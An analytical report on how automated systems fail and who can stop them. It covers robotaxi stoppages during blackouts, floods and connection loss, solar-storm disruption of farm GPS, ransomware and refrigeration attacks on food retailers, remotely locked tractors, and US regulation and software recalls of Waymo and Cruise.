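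Waymo's staff fell behind on December 20 because too many requests came at once, though the total number was probably manageable. The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its paper *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every crossing had needed two minutes of an agent's time, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 200 minutes, and the cars drove in the blackout for nearly six hours before Waymo suspended its service.

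### The Fourth of July jam

On July 4, 2026, crowds gathered in the Presidio, a park in northern San Francisco, to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos became stranded in the traffic afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people there lost phone service, and Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help.

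Some cars ran out of charge, so remote advice couldn't move them and they had to wait for a tow truck. Clearing them took several hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). They had probably been low on charge before the jam began. If a stationary robotaxi uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, three hours of waiting would use only about a tenth of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery.

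Waymo's share of the blame is hard to determine. The bridge was closed, and the crowd would have caused a jam even without robotaxis. Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, wrote to the city blaming Waymo for many of the obstructions. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state immobilized driverless cars had ultimately brought traffic to a standstill.

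### Floods

In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek. On May 20 another got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio already closed, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Only one car in Atlanta needed recovery, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports. But every car with the same software might make the same mistake, so Waymo also stopped the cars in those cities that had driven without trouble.

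On November 18, 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped at the edge of floodwater. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one halted on Oak Street at about 10:20 am and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. Stopping short of deep water is safer for the passenger than driving into it, but it blocks the traffic behind.

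Waymo said it had reduced its fleet ahead of the storm, then paused the whole service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Before the next storm, it closed the Bay Area service at 4 am on November 23, citing forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)).

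### Wuhan

The most sudden failure was in Wuhan, where Baidu runs its largest driverless service. Police began receiving reports of Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road at 8:57 pm on March 31, 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Estimates range from 80 to more than 100 vehicles. Many were on ring roads, some on elevated sections where passengers could not safely walk away.

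Police said early on that a system failure was probably responsible. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's central computers and were programmed to stop in place when that happened, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). It also reports that several drivers could not avoid the stopped cars and rear-ended them, though police reported no injuries. As of September, Baidu had still not explained the failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

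If the published explanation is right, the cars in Wuhan stopped because their connection failed, not because of a difficult junction or a flooded street, and they could have been driving normally until then. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car with a broken sensor on a quiet street, but 100 cars stopping at once on fast roads create a new hazard for everyone else.

The emergency phone line also failed for some passengers. One reached an agent within seconds of pressing the help button. Another pressed it repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before getting through, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Some people waited nearly two hours.

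Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. It returned four months later in three districts, mostly on suburban roads with less traffic.

### The solar storm of May 2024

The strongest solar storm in about 20 years reached Earth on May 10, 2024, when American farmers had planted only about half of their corn. It disturbed the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that delays satellite signals.

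During the storm, this delay changed quickly and varied over short distances. The error at a base station no longer matched the tractor's, so applying the correction signal could make the tractor's calculated position less accurate. Some receivers also lost track of satellites altogether.

LandMark Implement, a Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska, warned that rows planted during the storm might not be where the tractor had recorded them. A farmer who followed those records weeks later to spray or cultivate could drive over the crop.

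Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, estimated that affected farms lost an average of about $17,000 each. A widely repeated estimate of the national loss is about $500 million. Together, they imply that around 29,000 farms lost money, or 1.5% of the country's farms. Both estimates are rough, partly because heavy rain had already delayed planting that spring.

Even $500 million is less than 1% of the value of that year's corn crop, although farmers widely used automatic steering. An operator in the cab could notice the tractor drifting and take the wheel. Tillage doesn't need centimetre accuracy, so it could continue. Steering by hand was harder during planting, because many newer planters lack the arm that scratches a guide line in the soil for the next pass.

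Many farmers could wait. Agronomists at Purdue University estimate that each day of delay in planting corn in mid-May reduces the yield by roughly half a percent. On 1,000 unplanted acres expected to yield 200 bushels each, a two-day delay would reduce the harvest by about 2,000 bushels, worth $9,000 at $4.50 a bushel.

Waiting out an outage would do more harm to some farms if their tractors were driverless. A two-day outage would put Quint Pottinger's farm in Kentucky about 160 acres behind. He could steer his slow tractor himself, but he would have to work very long days to keep up.

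The equipment that farm guidance depends on can also fail when space weather is calm. In April 2023 an Inmarsat communications satellite lost power, and farmers in Australia and New Zealand lost correction signals during seeding. In July 2025 a software failure interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours. Pottinger uses Starlink as a backup connection. Jamming linked to the war in Ukraine has also disrupted satellite positioning around the Baltic.

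A regional power cut stops every milking robot in the area at once, and a farmer can't milk 60 cows by hand, so a dairy with robots needs a generator.

### What the remedies cost

A car that can cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed without asking for confirmation needs neither a remote agent nor a phone signal. Waymo has moved in this direction by telling its cars which areas have lost power, so they send fewer requests for confirmation. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle lost communications by themselves.

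The drawback is losing a second opinion that might prevent a crash. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. That rules out an incident rate above about one in 2,300 with 95% confidence, which is not very reassuring for a junction with pedestrians. Some of those crossings also had an agent's approval, so they don't show how well the cars do alone. But agents make mistakes too, as in the Austin school bus case.

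**Keeping staff in reserve.** Increasing the number of agents from 70 to 200 would mean staffing 130 more desks around the clock. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would cost about $34 million a year, or $1.30 for each of Waymo's roughly 26 million annual rides. On-call agents would cost less, but they might log in too late because the surge in the example lasts only ten minutes. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors in March that it had improved its surge staffing, but gave no numbers. More agents would not have helped the cars that had no signal on July 4.

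When a tractor loses satellite positioning, motion sensors can keep it on its line briefly, but their errors add up. Cameras can follow rows that have already come up, which helps with spraying but not with planting bare soil. A second satellite system doesn't help much in a solar storm, because its signals pass through the same disturbed upper atmosphere. A mechanical marker arm works for planting, but it adds perhaps a few thousand dollars to the price of a planter and needs an operator to follow the line. For an event as rare as the 2024 storm, many farmers would reasonably prefer to wait for it to pass.

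Withdrawing robotaxis from service is the most dependable way to keep them from blocking a flooded street, as long as the company acts early enough. On December 20, the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, because many cars were already stuck or still on their way back. The company also needs advance warning, which it can get for a holiday or a storm but not for a substation fire. San Francisco sends "avoid the area" messages that could keep cars away from a single emergency, but in March Waymo would not commit to building them into its software.

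The Bay Area has a little over half of Waymo's California cars, so a day without service there cancels perhaps 28,000 rides. If the average fare is $20, Waymo loses about $560,000. Passengers can still use buses, taxis and their own cars, and on November 23 officials were already asking people not to travel unnecessarily. Withdrawing the cars would be much harder if robotaxis had replaced most of those alternatives, because people would lose their transport just when some needed to evacuate. Smith and fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley want emergency planners to prepare for that degree of dependence now.

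## Can an attacker or a supplier stop the machines?

Attackers have disrupted large food companies for a few days to several weeks, and in October 2026 they ruined chilled and frozen food in hundreds of French shops overnight. Some suppliers can disable a tractor or a bus remotely. So far the attacks have caused gaps on shop shelves and heavy losses but no general food shortage, mostly because other companies kept working and staff did part of the job by hand.

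An attack, unlike a solar storm or a substation fire, can be timed. In April 2022 the FBI warned American farm cooperatives about ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay. Ransomware had hit six grain cooperatives during the autumn 2021 harvest and two more in early 2022, shortly before planting.

### Six attacks on the food supply

| Victim | What stopped | How long | Reported cost | What people did meanwhile |
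|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, meat, May 2021 | All its US beef plants, slaughter in Australia | About four days | $11 million ransom | Waited, then made up the lost production |
| Blue Yonder, software, November 2024 | Warehouse and staff-scheduling systems at several retailers | Days to weeks | Not published | Used backup procedures and paper |
| Marks & Spencer, April 2025 | Online clothing orders, automated allocation of food | Six weeks or more online | About £300 million in profit, before insurance and savings | Allocated food to stores by hand |
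| United Natural Foods, wholesaler, June 2025 | Electronic ordering, many deliveries | About three weeks | $350–400 million in sales | Processed orders by hand |
| Ahold Delhaize, supermarkets, October 2026 | Several Dutch warehouses, online shopping | Three days for warehouses, 11 for online orders | €200–250 million in sales | Kept the stores open |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Refrigeration in about 700 shops | About six hours | Tens of millions of euros at one chain | Threw food away and restocked |

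The attack on JBS affected the largest share of national supply. The beef plants that closed produced almost a quarter of American beef, according to SupplyChainBrain, but JBS said in a statement quoted by Just Food that it lost less than one day's production. The attack began on the Sunday before Memorial Day, when many American plants close anyway, and JBS had backups. Most plants were already running when JBS paid the ransom, according to BTW Media, so the payment didn't reopen them. In Reuters' *JBS paid $11M to end cyberattack* (2021), the head of JBS's US business says the company paid to prevent any potential risk to customers.

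JBS, Marks & Spencer, United Natural Foods and Ahold Delhaize all switched off some of their own systems. A company that doesn't know how far an intruder has got can't trust the orders its computers issue, so shutting them down may be the safest choice. Ahold Delhaize (2026) calls its shutdown a precaution and says the investigation has confirmed that it was right. An attack may therefore stop a warehouse crane or a slaughter line that the attacker never tampered with, and the length of the stoppage depends largely on how quickly the company can check and restart its systems.

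The attack on Blue Yonder disrupted companies that used its software, though they had not been attacked themselves. Morrisons, a British supermarket that used the software in its warehouses for fresh food, warned convenience stores that availability of some products could drop to 60% of normal. Sainsbury's, another British customer, recovered within days. Starbucks managers had to record employees' hours by hand.

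### The week at Albert Heijn

A likely cyberattack began disrupting Albert Heijn, the largest Dutch supermarket chain and part of Ahold Delhaize, on the afternoon of Sunday, October 11, 2026. By Monday, work had stopped completely at some of the chain's six Dutch distribution centers, according to *Albert Heijn and sister chains abroad hit by likely cyberattack* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Suppliers had reportedly received an email asking them to deliver only to the center at Zaandam. An employee told Hart van Nederland that a store in Utrecht got no fruit or vegetables (*Lege schappen bij Albert Heijn*, 2026).

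The checkouts kept working throughout. IntelFusions' *A week on, Albert Heijn still can't take online orders* (2026) describes a recovery in stages. Electronic shelf labels, stuck on the previous week's prices, were correct again on Tuesday. The distribution centers were working again by Wednesday evening, and by Thursday evening the company said its shelves were full. Online ordering was down for 11 days, according to trend.at's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Ahold Millionen* (2026).

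The lost sales come to roughly one day's revenue for the whole group, but Ahold Delhaize expects its operating profit to fall by €75–100 million (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales*). That is nearly 40% of the lost sales, although the company normally keeps only about 4% of sales as operating profit. Wages and rent still have to be paid when a warehouse is idle, and unsold fresh food soon becomes waste.

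### The refrigerators

On the night the Albert Heijn shutdown began, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators and freezers across France. The Dutch cybersecurity agency saw no reason to connect the two incidents. French stores reached 50°C for about six hours, and the chain Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a day, according to Leicester and Corder (2026), in *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing*. Arriving staff found pools of water under the freezers. Haq (2026) reports in *Thousands of refrigerators were hacked across France. How worried should you be?* that the attack affected around 700 food retailers. Stores were restocking two days later.

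It happened again three weeks later. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) lists dozens of affected stores in seven countries, from Ireland to Estonia. Christophe Hansen, the European commissioner for food, called the attack a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply but said food security was not under threat.

These attacks differ from the others in the table because they made machines destroy food. Staff can take an order by phone, but if a freezer warms up, they can only move the food somewhere cold, and at night there may be nobody in the shop to do it. The store loses the spoiled food even if it restocks quickly.

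Food that warms up and then cools again before anyone notices is also a health risk. Five American agencies warned in November of fires and of harm to people who eat badly stored food, according to IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026). They added that staff might be unable to see the current temperature. A standalone thermometer would still show it, but only to someone standing in front of the freezer.

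It isn't obvious who should have prevented the French attack. Intermarché's owner said that the Danish manufacturer Danfoss managed the affected systems and that it was up to Danfoss to file a criminal complaint (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). Danfoss replied that most of the affected systems were older products and that its own computers were unaffected, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026). Although the shop owned the food and the freezer, its staff and head office may not have been in charge of the controls.

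### Did automatic ordering make the shortages worse?

One view is that the software only exposed a supply that was already fragile. Supermarkets hold little fresh food however they order it, so any interruption soon empties the shelves. Suppose a store ends Monday with 57 packs of chicken and sells 40 on Tuesday. If Wednesday's delivery doesn't come, it has 17 packs for customers who would have bought 42. A manager ordering by hand would run out almost as fast, because chicken spoils within days and can't be stockpiled.

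That explains why fresh food disappeared first at Albert Heijn, but the shortage at United Natural Foods came from losing the information about what to send where. The wholesaler supplies 30,000 locations from 52 distribution centers, and CyberScoop reports that its unfilled orders led to both empty shelves and spoilage. A business that had never moved its ordering onto computers could not have lost that information in this way.

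United Natural Foods switched to processing orders by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and spent about $20 million on workarounds. It restored electronic ordering and invoicing after about three weeks (The Record). SecurityWeek puts the expected loss of sales at $350–400 million. The company normally sells about $87 million of goods a day, or some $1.8 billion in three weeks. If all the lost sales fell in those weeks, it still did about four fifths of its usual business. The first week was worse than this average. A photograph in Fortune (2025) shows empty shelves at a Whole Foods in New York five days after the company found the intrusion.

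Marks & Spencer gives the best idea of what manual work costs. Its food sales rose by 7.8% in the half-year that included the attack (Grocery Gazette's *M&S profits halve after cyber attack, but recovery ‘on track’*), so people evidently kept food moving, though they often sent the wrong amounts. The operating margin fell from 5.1% to 2%, largely because food allocated by hand had to be marked down or thrown away (Food Manufacture's *M&S profits hit hard* (2025)). Higher taxes and a packaging levy also contributed, and the half-year includes months after the systems had recovered, so the comparison is rough.

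Automatic ordering made these shortages worse because goods that existed could not reach the shelf, but supermarkets would not necessarily have fewer shortages without it. The extra waste at Marks & Spencer suggests that the software orders much better than staff do on ordinary days, though some of that waste must have come from lack of practice, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. A retailer could reduce the damage by rehearsing for outages, or by keeping a recent copy of each store's usual order for a warehouse to send when the live system is down. The old order would not match what the store needed, but it would usually be much better than no delivery.

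### One farm in Switzerland

Attacks also reach businesses with no IT department. According to reports in 2024, attackers locked the computer that received data from a milking robot at a dairy farm in the Swiss canton of Zug and demanded $10,000. The farmer refused to pay. The robot kept milking, and losing a few days of milk records mattered little.

But the farmer also lost information about the cows' health and pregnancies. One cow's calf died in the womb, and without the data he realized too late that something was wrong. The vet could not save the cow. The vet's bills and a new computer cost roughly €6,400.

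We can't be certain that the data would have saved either animal, since farmers with complete records also lose calves. But the case shows that a machine can keep doing the physical work while the person loses the means to supervise it. A paper list of due dates on the barn wall would be a cheap backup.

### Tractors that lock

In spring 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. Some of the machines went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the thieves tried to use the machines, they found that somebody had locked them remotely. The thieves may still have made some money by selling the parts.

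Few people objected to disabling stolen combines, but whoever controls a machine's software could use the same lock against a farmer who had paid for the machine. A government could order a manufacturer to do this during a trade dispute, or an intruder could try to do it. I know of no manufacturer that has disabled farm machines across a country, and one that did would find it hard to sell tractors there again.

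Farmers' everyday dispute with manufacturers is about repairs. A modern tractor has many electronic controllers, and after a breakdown it may not run properly until someone uses diagnostic software to clear a fault or register a new part. Farmers complained that Deere gave its dealers the full software and its customers a weaker version. At planting time, a farmer loses as much corn from a two-day wait for a dealer's technician as from a two-day satellite outage.

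Deere promised wider access to manuals and tools in a 2023 agreement with the American Farm Bureau, and Colorado passed a law that year requiring manufacturers to provide them. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, alleging that it had monopolized repairs. Deere denies this. In July 2025 it began selling a more capable repair tool for $195 a year per machine. To settle a separate class action by farmers, it agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million and keep repair tools available for ten years, but this did not end the Commission's case.

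Manufacturers argue that open access would let owners switch off emissions controls or safety limits, and that every extra tool gives attackers another way in. The concern about attackers is reasonable for tools that work over the internet, but much weaker for a tool that a mechanic plugs into a tractor in the yard. Independent repair also has a security benefit, because a farm that can fix its tractor locally can keep working when the manufacturer's systems are down.

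### When the supplier goes out of business

A supplier can also stop machines by going out of business. Monarch Tractor, a Californian company, sold electric tractors that could work with or without a driver. In November 2025 it warned employees that it might have to shut down. A dealer had already sued it, claiming that the tractors could not drive themselves as promised.

A Monarch has a seat and a steering wheel, so an owner can still drive it if the self-driving service ends. Parts and software fixes are harder to replace. Sabanto's kits carry less of this risk, because a farmer whose kit stops working still has an ordinary tractor from a large manufacturer. On a farm like Quint Pottinger's, though, the owner would need to find someone to drive a slow tractor for very long days.

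The bankruptcy of the electric carmaker Fisker in June 2024 shows the risk of relying on a manufacturer to keep a car's software running. A New York leasing company agreed to buy about 3,000 of Fisker's unsold cars, then learned that Fisker could not simply move them from its own servers to the buyer's. The leasing company later arranged to pay for continued access. Private owners, whose cars depended on a service that nobody was obliged to keep running, formed an association to find parts and keep the software working.

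A contract can deal with some of this in advance by requiring the supplier to leave a copy of its software with a third party, who releases it to customers if the company fails. The code is of limited use to a single farmer, though, so somebody would still have to maintain it for all of them.

### Foreign software on the road

American officials worry that a hostile government could use a car's software to collect data or interfere with the car. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned the sale of new passenger vehicles that use certain Chinese or Russian software for outside communications or automated driving, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to communications hardware in model year 2030.

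The rule effectively keeps Baidu's, Pony.ai's and WeRide's driving systems out of American robotaxis. Waymo's new Ojai is a more complicated case because Chinese-owned Zeekr builds the vehicle, but Waymo says it installs the driving system and communications itself, in the United States.

Ownership is an imperfect test of security. It addresses the risk that Beijing or Moscow will order a supplier to act, but an American supplier with careless security would pass. The rule also covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, which leaves out heavy trucks, most buses and large tractors. Carmakers may keep code written before March 17, 2026, provided that no Chinese or Russian supplier maintains it afterwards. That removes the foreign supplier's access, but it also prevents the people who know the code best from fixing it.

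In 2025, Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, tested two electric buses inside a mine, cut off from outside signals, to find out what their manufacturers could access remotely. Yutong, a Chinese company, could update its bus remotely and had access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, could not receive remote updates. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and Yutong says it follows the law wherever it operates.

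Ruter responded by tightening its requirements for new buses and planning ways to check or block signals before they reach the vehicle. Controlling the connection seems more sensible than scrapping the buses, especially since other manufacturers also send remote updates. Denmark and Britain began looking into their own Yutong buses after the test.

### One center or many?

The best argument for central control is that it allows quick repairs. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers showed that they could interfere with a moving Jeep from miles away. The company posted USB sticks to owners, who had to install the fix themselves or visit a dealer. A company that runs its own robotaxis can update the whole fleet without relying on owners to act.

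The refrigerator attacks partly support this argument. Most of the affected French systems were older products. *European supermarket fridges hit with suspected cyber attack* (Buckingham, 2026) reports that the Swedish supermarket group ICA said the affected stores used an outside supplier and were not on its central network. ICA's own systems were not affected. Leaving each shop to look after its own equipment evidently did not keep the shops safe.

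But central control also lets a stoppage spread. Ahold Delhaize's shutdown in October affected most of its brands on both sides of the Atlantic, and Blue Yonder's failure affected retailers that compete with one another. Anyone who gains control of an update system could send a harmful command as quickly as the company sends a repair.

The number of separate owners is a poor measure of this risk, because attackers can reach several companies at once through equipment the companies have in common. They reached stores of Intermarché, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Coopérative U this way on the same night, although the four are separately managed rivals. The same could happen to separately owned farms if most of them relied on two or three suppliers of guidance and repair software.

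Sending an update to a few machines first limits the damage from a mistake. If Waymo tried a change on 1% of its 4,000 cars, a faulty change would affect 40 of them. But an urgent repair would reach the other 3,960 later, and an intruder who controlled the update system might skip the trial.

Limits built into the machine are better protection, as long as nobody can change them remotely. No food freezer needs to stay at 50°C for six hours, so a separate thermostat that cut off the heat could have saved much of the food, whoever sent the command. A tractor could let its owner drive it by hand after it loses contact with the manufacturer, though a thief could then drive it away too. Robotaxis are harder to protect this way, because a car that can reject its operator's commands is dangerous when those commands are correct. Central control of robotaxis is probably worth the risk as long as other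 transport can replace the fleet for a few days. Refrigerators and tractors need central control less, since they can do their basic work without outside instructions.

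## Who can stop driverless vehicles, and do ordered repairs work?

In the United States, a state can take driverless vehicles off its roads within days. The federal government relies mainly on recalls, and the cars usually stay on the road during a recall. Waymo can install new software on its whole fleet in about two weeks, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after repairs meant to prevent both. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

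### Who decides what

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while the states have regulated drivers. That division is awkward for driverless vehicles because the vehicle itself does the driving.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, writes the safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. A new driving system doesn't need federal approval before it goes on the road. A company needs a federal exemption only if its vehicle lacks something the standards require, as Zoox's does.

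NHTSA can act once a vehicle is in use and appears to have a safety defect. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, may follow with a more technical analysis, and can then ask for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hear its arguments and then order a recall, which the company can challenge in court. Most companies recall vehicles voluntarily before NHTSA issues an order. If NHTSA later doubts that the repair works, it opens a recall query.

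Since 2021 a standing order has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, the most serious within five days. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28.

The order covers crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA began investigating that problem because of media reports, according to its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

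States issue permits and write traffic law. California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate vehicles without a human driver and another from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers. A 2025 law introduced Texas's first such permit, which the state's motor vehicle department can suspend.

Cities have little say in either state. In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars were getting in the way of firefighters.

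Congress has tried to pass a national law on driverless vehicles since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate did not. A House subcommittee approved a new version in February 2026. It would raise the number of exempt vehicles each manufacturer may sell in a year from 2,500 to 90,000, and would require companies to set out their evidence that a vehicle is safe. It would also limit what states can regulate. States still controlled permits in November, when California used its permits to restrict Waymo.

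### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the clearest example of what a state can do. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it normally did after a collision, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

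Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played them a video. The DMV said it had not seen the dragging and had learned of it later from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the end, and that employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, but it didn't get its permits back.

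Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never again carried the public without a driver.

The software repair took about a month, but it could not restore the regulators' trust. A permit system depends on that trust because officials judge a fleet mostly by what its operator tells them.

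### The school bus repair

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software release dated August 20, 2025. The software was already designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. After that, it could misclassify a Waymo car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

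Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | First known case. A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides not to wait for the next regular release |
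| November 5–17 | All 3,067 affected cars get the repair |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files it |

Every car had received the new software more than three weeks before the recall was formally filed. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the defect.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were traveling to and from school, but it had no power to order this. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 violations in Austin in a message asking Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. By late January the district had counted 23, and a spokesperson said the violations had continued after the repair, according to Education Week (2026). The district was still asking Waymo to stop.

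On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026).

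The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was widely in use for only about two months. Suppose NHTSA counted 20 incidents in those two months and 21 in the six months that followed. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3.5. The real totals are confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

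At least one later case had a different cause. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 was following a remote agent's mistaken advice, so no change to the car's priorities would have prevented the incident. Waymo may have repaired the defect it described while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

### The freeway repair

In the first construction-zone cases in Waymo's recall report, one car on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes to its operations. On May 18, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

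NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The cars either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, in which a sensible rule also overrode a more important one.

Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles and filed the recall on June 12. It installed the repair between June 16 and June 29. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

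According to the recall report, freeway driving began to resume on June 25. Passengers in California did not start getting freeway trips again until the end of July, so the earlier date may refer to other cities or to cars without passengers.

The repair soon failed. Drawing on the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Those three probably happened when cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, although *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the Burlingame incidents to November 5.

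Another Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It moved onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

The DMV's ban took effect on November 11 and became public six days later. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier restrictions and corrections had not ended the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem and that its cars can handle emergency scenes as well as construction zones. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

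Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume driverless freeway trips. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority.

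On November 19 Waymo filed a second freeway recall, for 4,488 vehicles. As of November 30 it had no software repair and was keeping its cars off freeways instead.

The absence of injuries is somewhat reassuring, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is small. Even if one entry in ten injured a road worker, there would be about a 31% chance of no injuries in 11 entries. Highway crews also have little protection from a car that drives between the cones at speed.

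### Are software recalls faster?

A mechanical recall is slow because the manufacturer has to make a part, find the owners and persuade them to visit a dealer. In the United States, roughly a third of recalled cars typically remain unrepaired after a year and a half. Years after their first notice, some drivers were still using cars with recalled Takata airbags, which can explode and throw out metal.

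Waymo avoids all of this because it owns the cars. It reached all 3,067 cars in the school bus recall in 12 days and all 3,871 in the first freeway recall in 13 days. Software recalls are clearly better at getting a repair into vehicles quickly.

They do less well if the clock starts with the first known incident and stops when the dangerous behavior does.

| Defect | First known incident or inquiry | New software | What happened next |
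|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | Federal inquiry, May 13, 2024 | Released from November 7, 2024 | Recall filed in May 2025 |
| Passing school buses | September 22, 2025 | On all cars after 56 days | More violations |
| Entering freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | On all cars after 79 days | At least 11 more incidents |
| Entering floodwater | April 20, 2026 | Still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall | Another car got stuck in May |
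| Misreading police directing traffic | Not published | On all cars by November 6, 2026 | Too early to tell |

The gate recall covers software that Waymo had begun replacing six months earlier, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Recall dates therefore don't reliably show how long a software defect lasted, because a company may fix the software well before it files the recall.

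In the flood recall, by contrast, Waymo immediately updated its maps and tightened its weather limits, and NHTSA (2026) confirmed that every affected car had those changes by April 20. The changes made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not enable them to recognize it.

The repair to how Waymo's cars respond to police directing traffic followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signal, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

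The difficult part of a software recall is finding out whether the change worked. A mechanic can see that a replacement brake hose is sound, but a company that changes how a car weighs one hazard against another has to test the change in simulation and then wait for its cars to encounter enough real school buses to judge the result.

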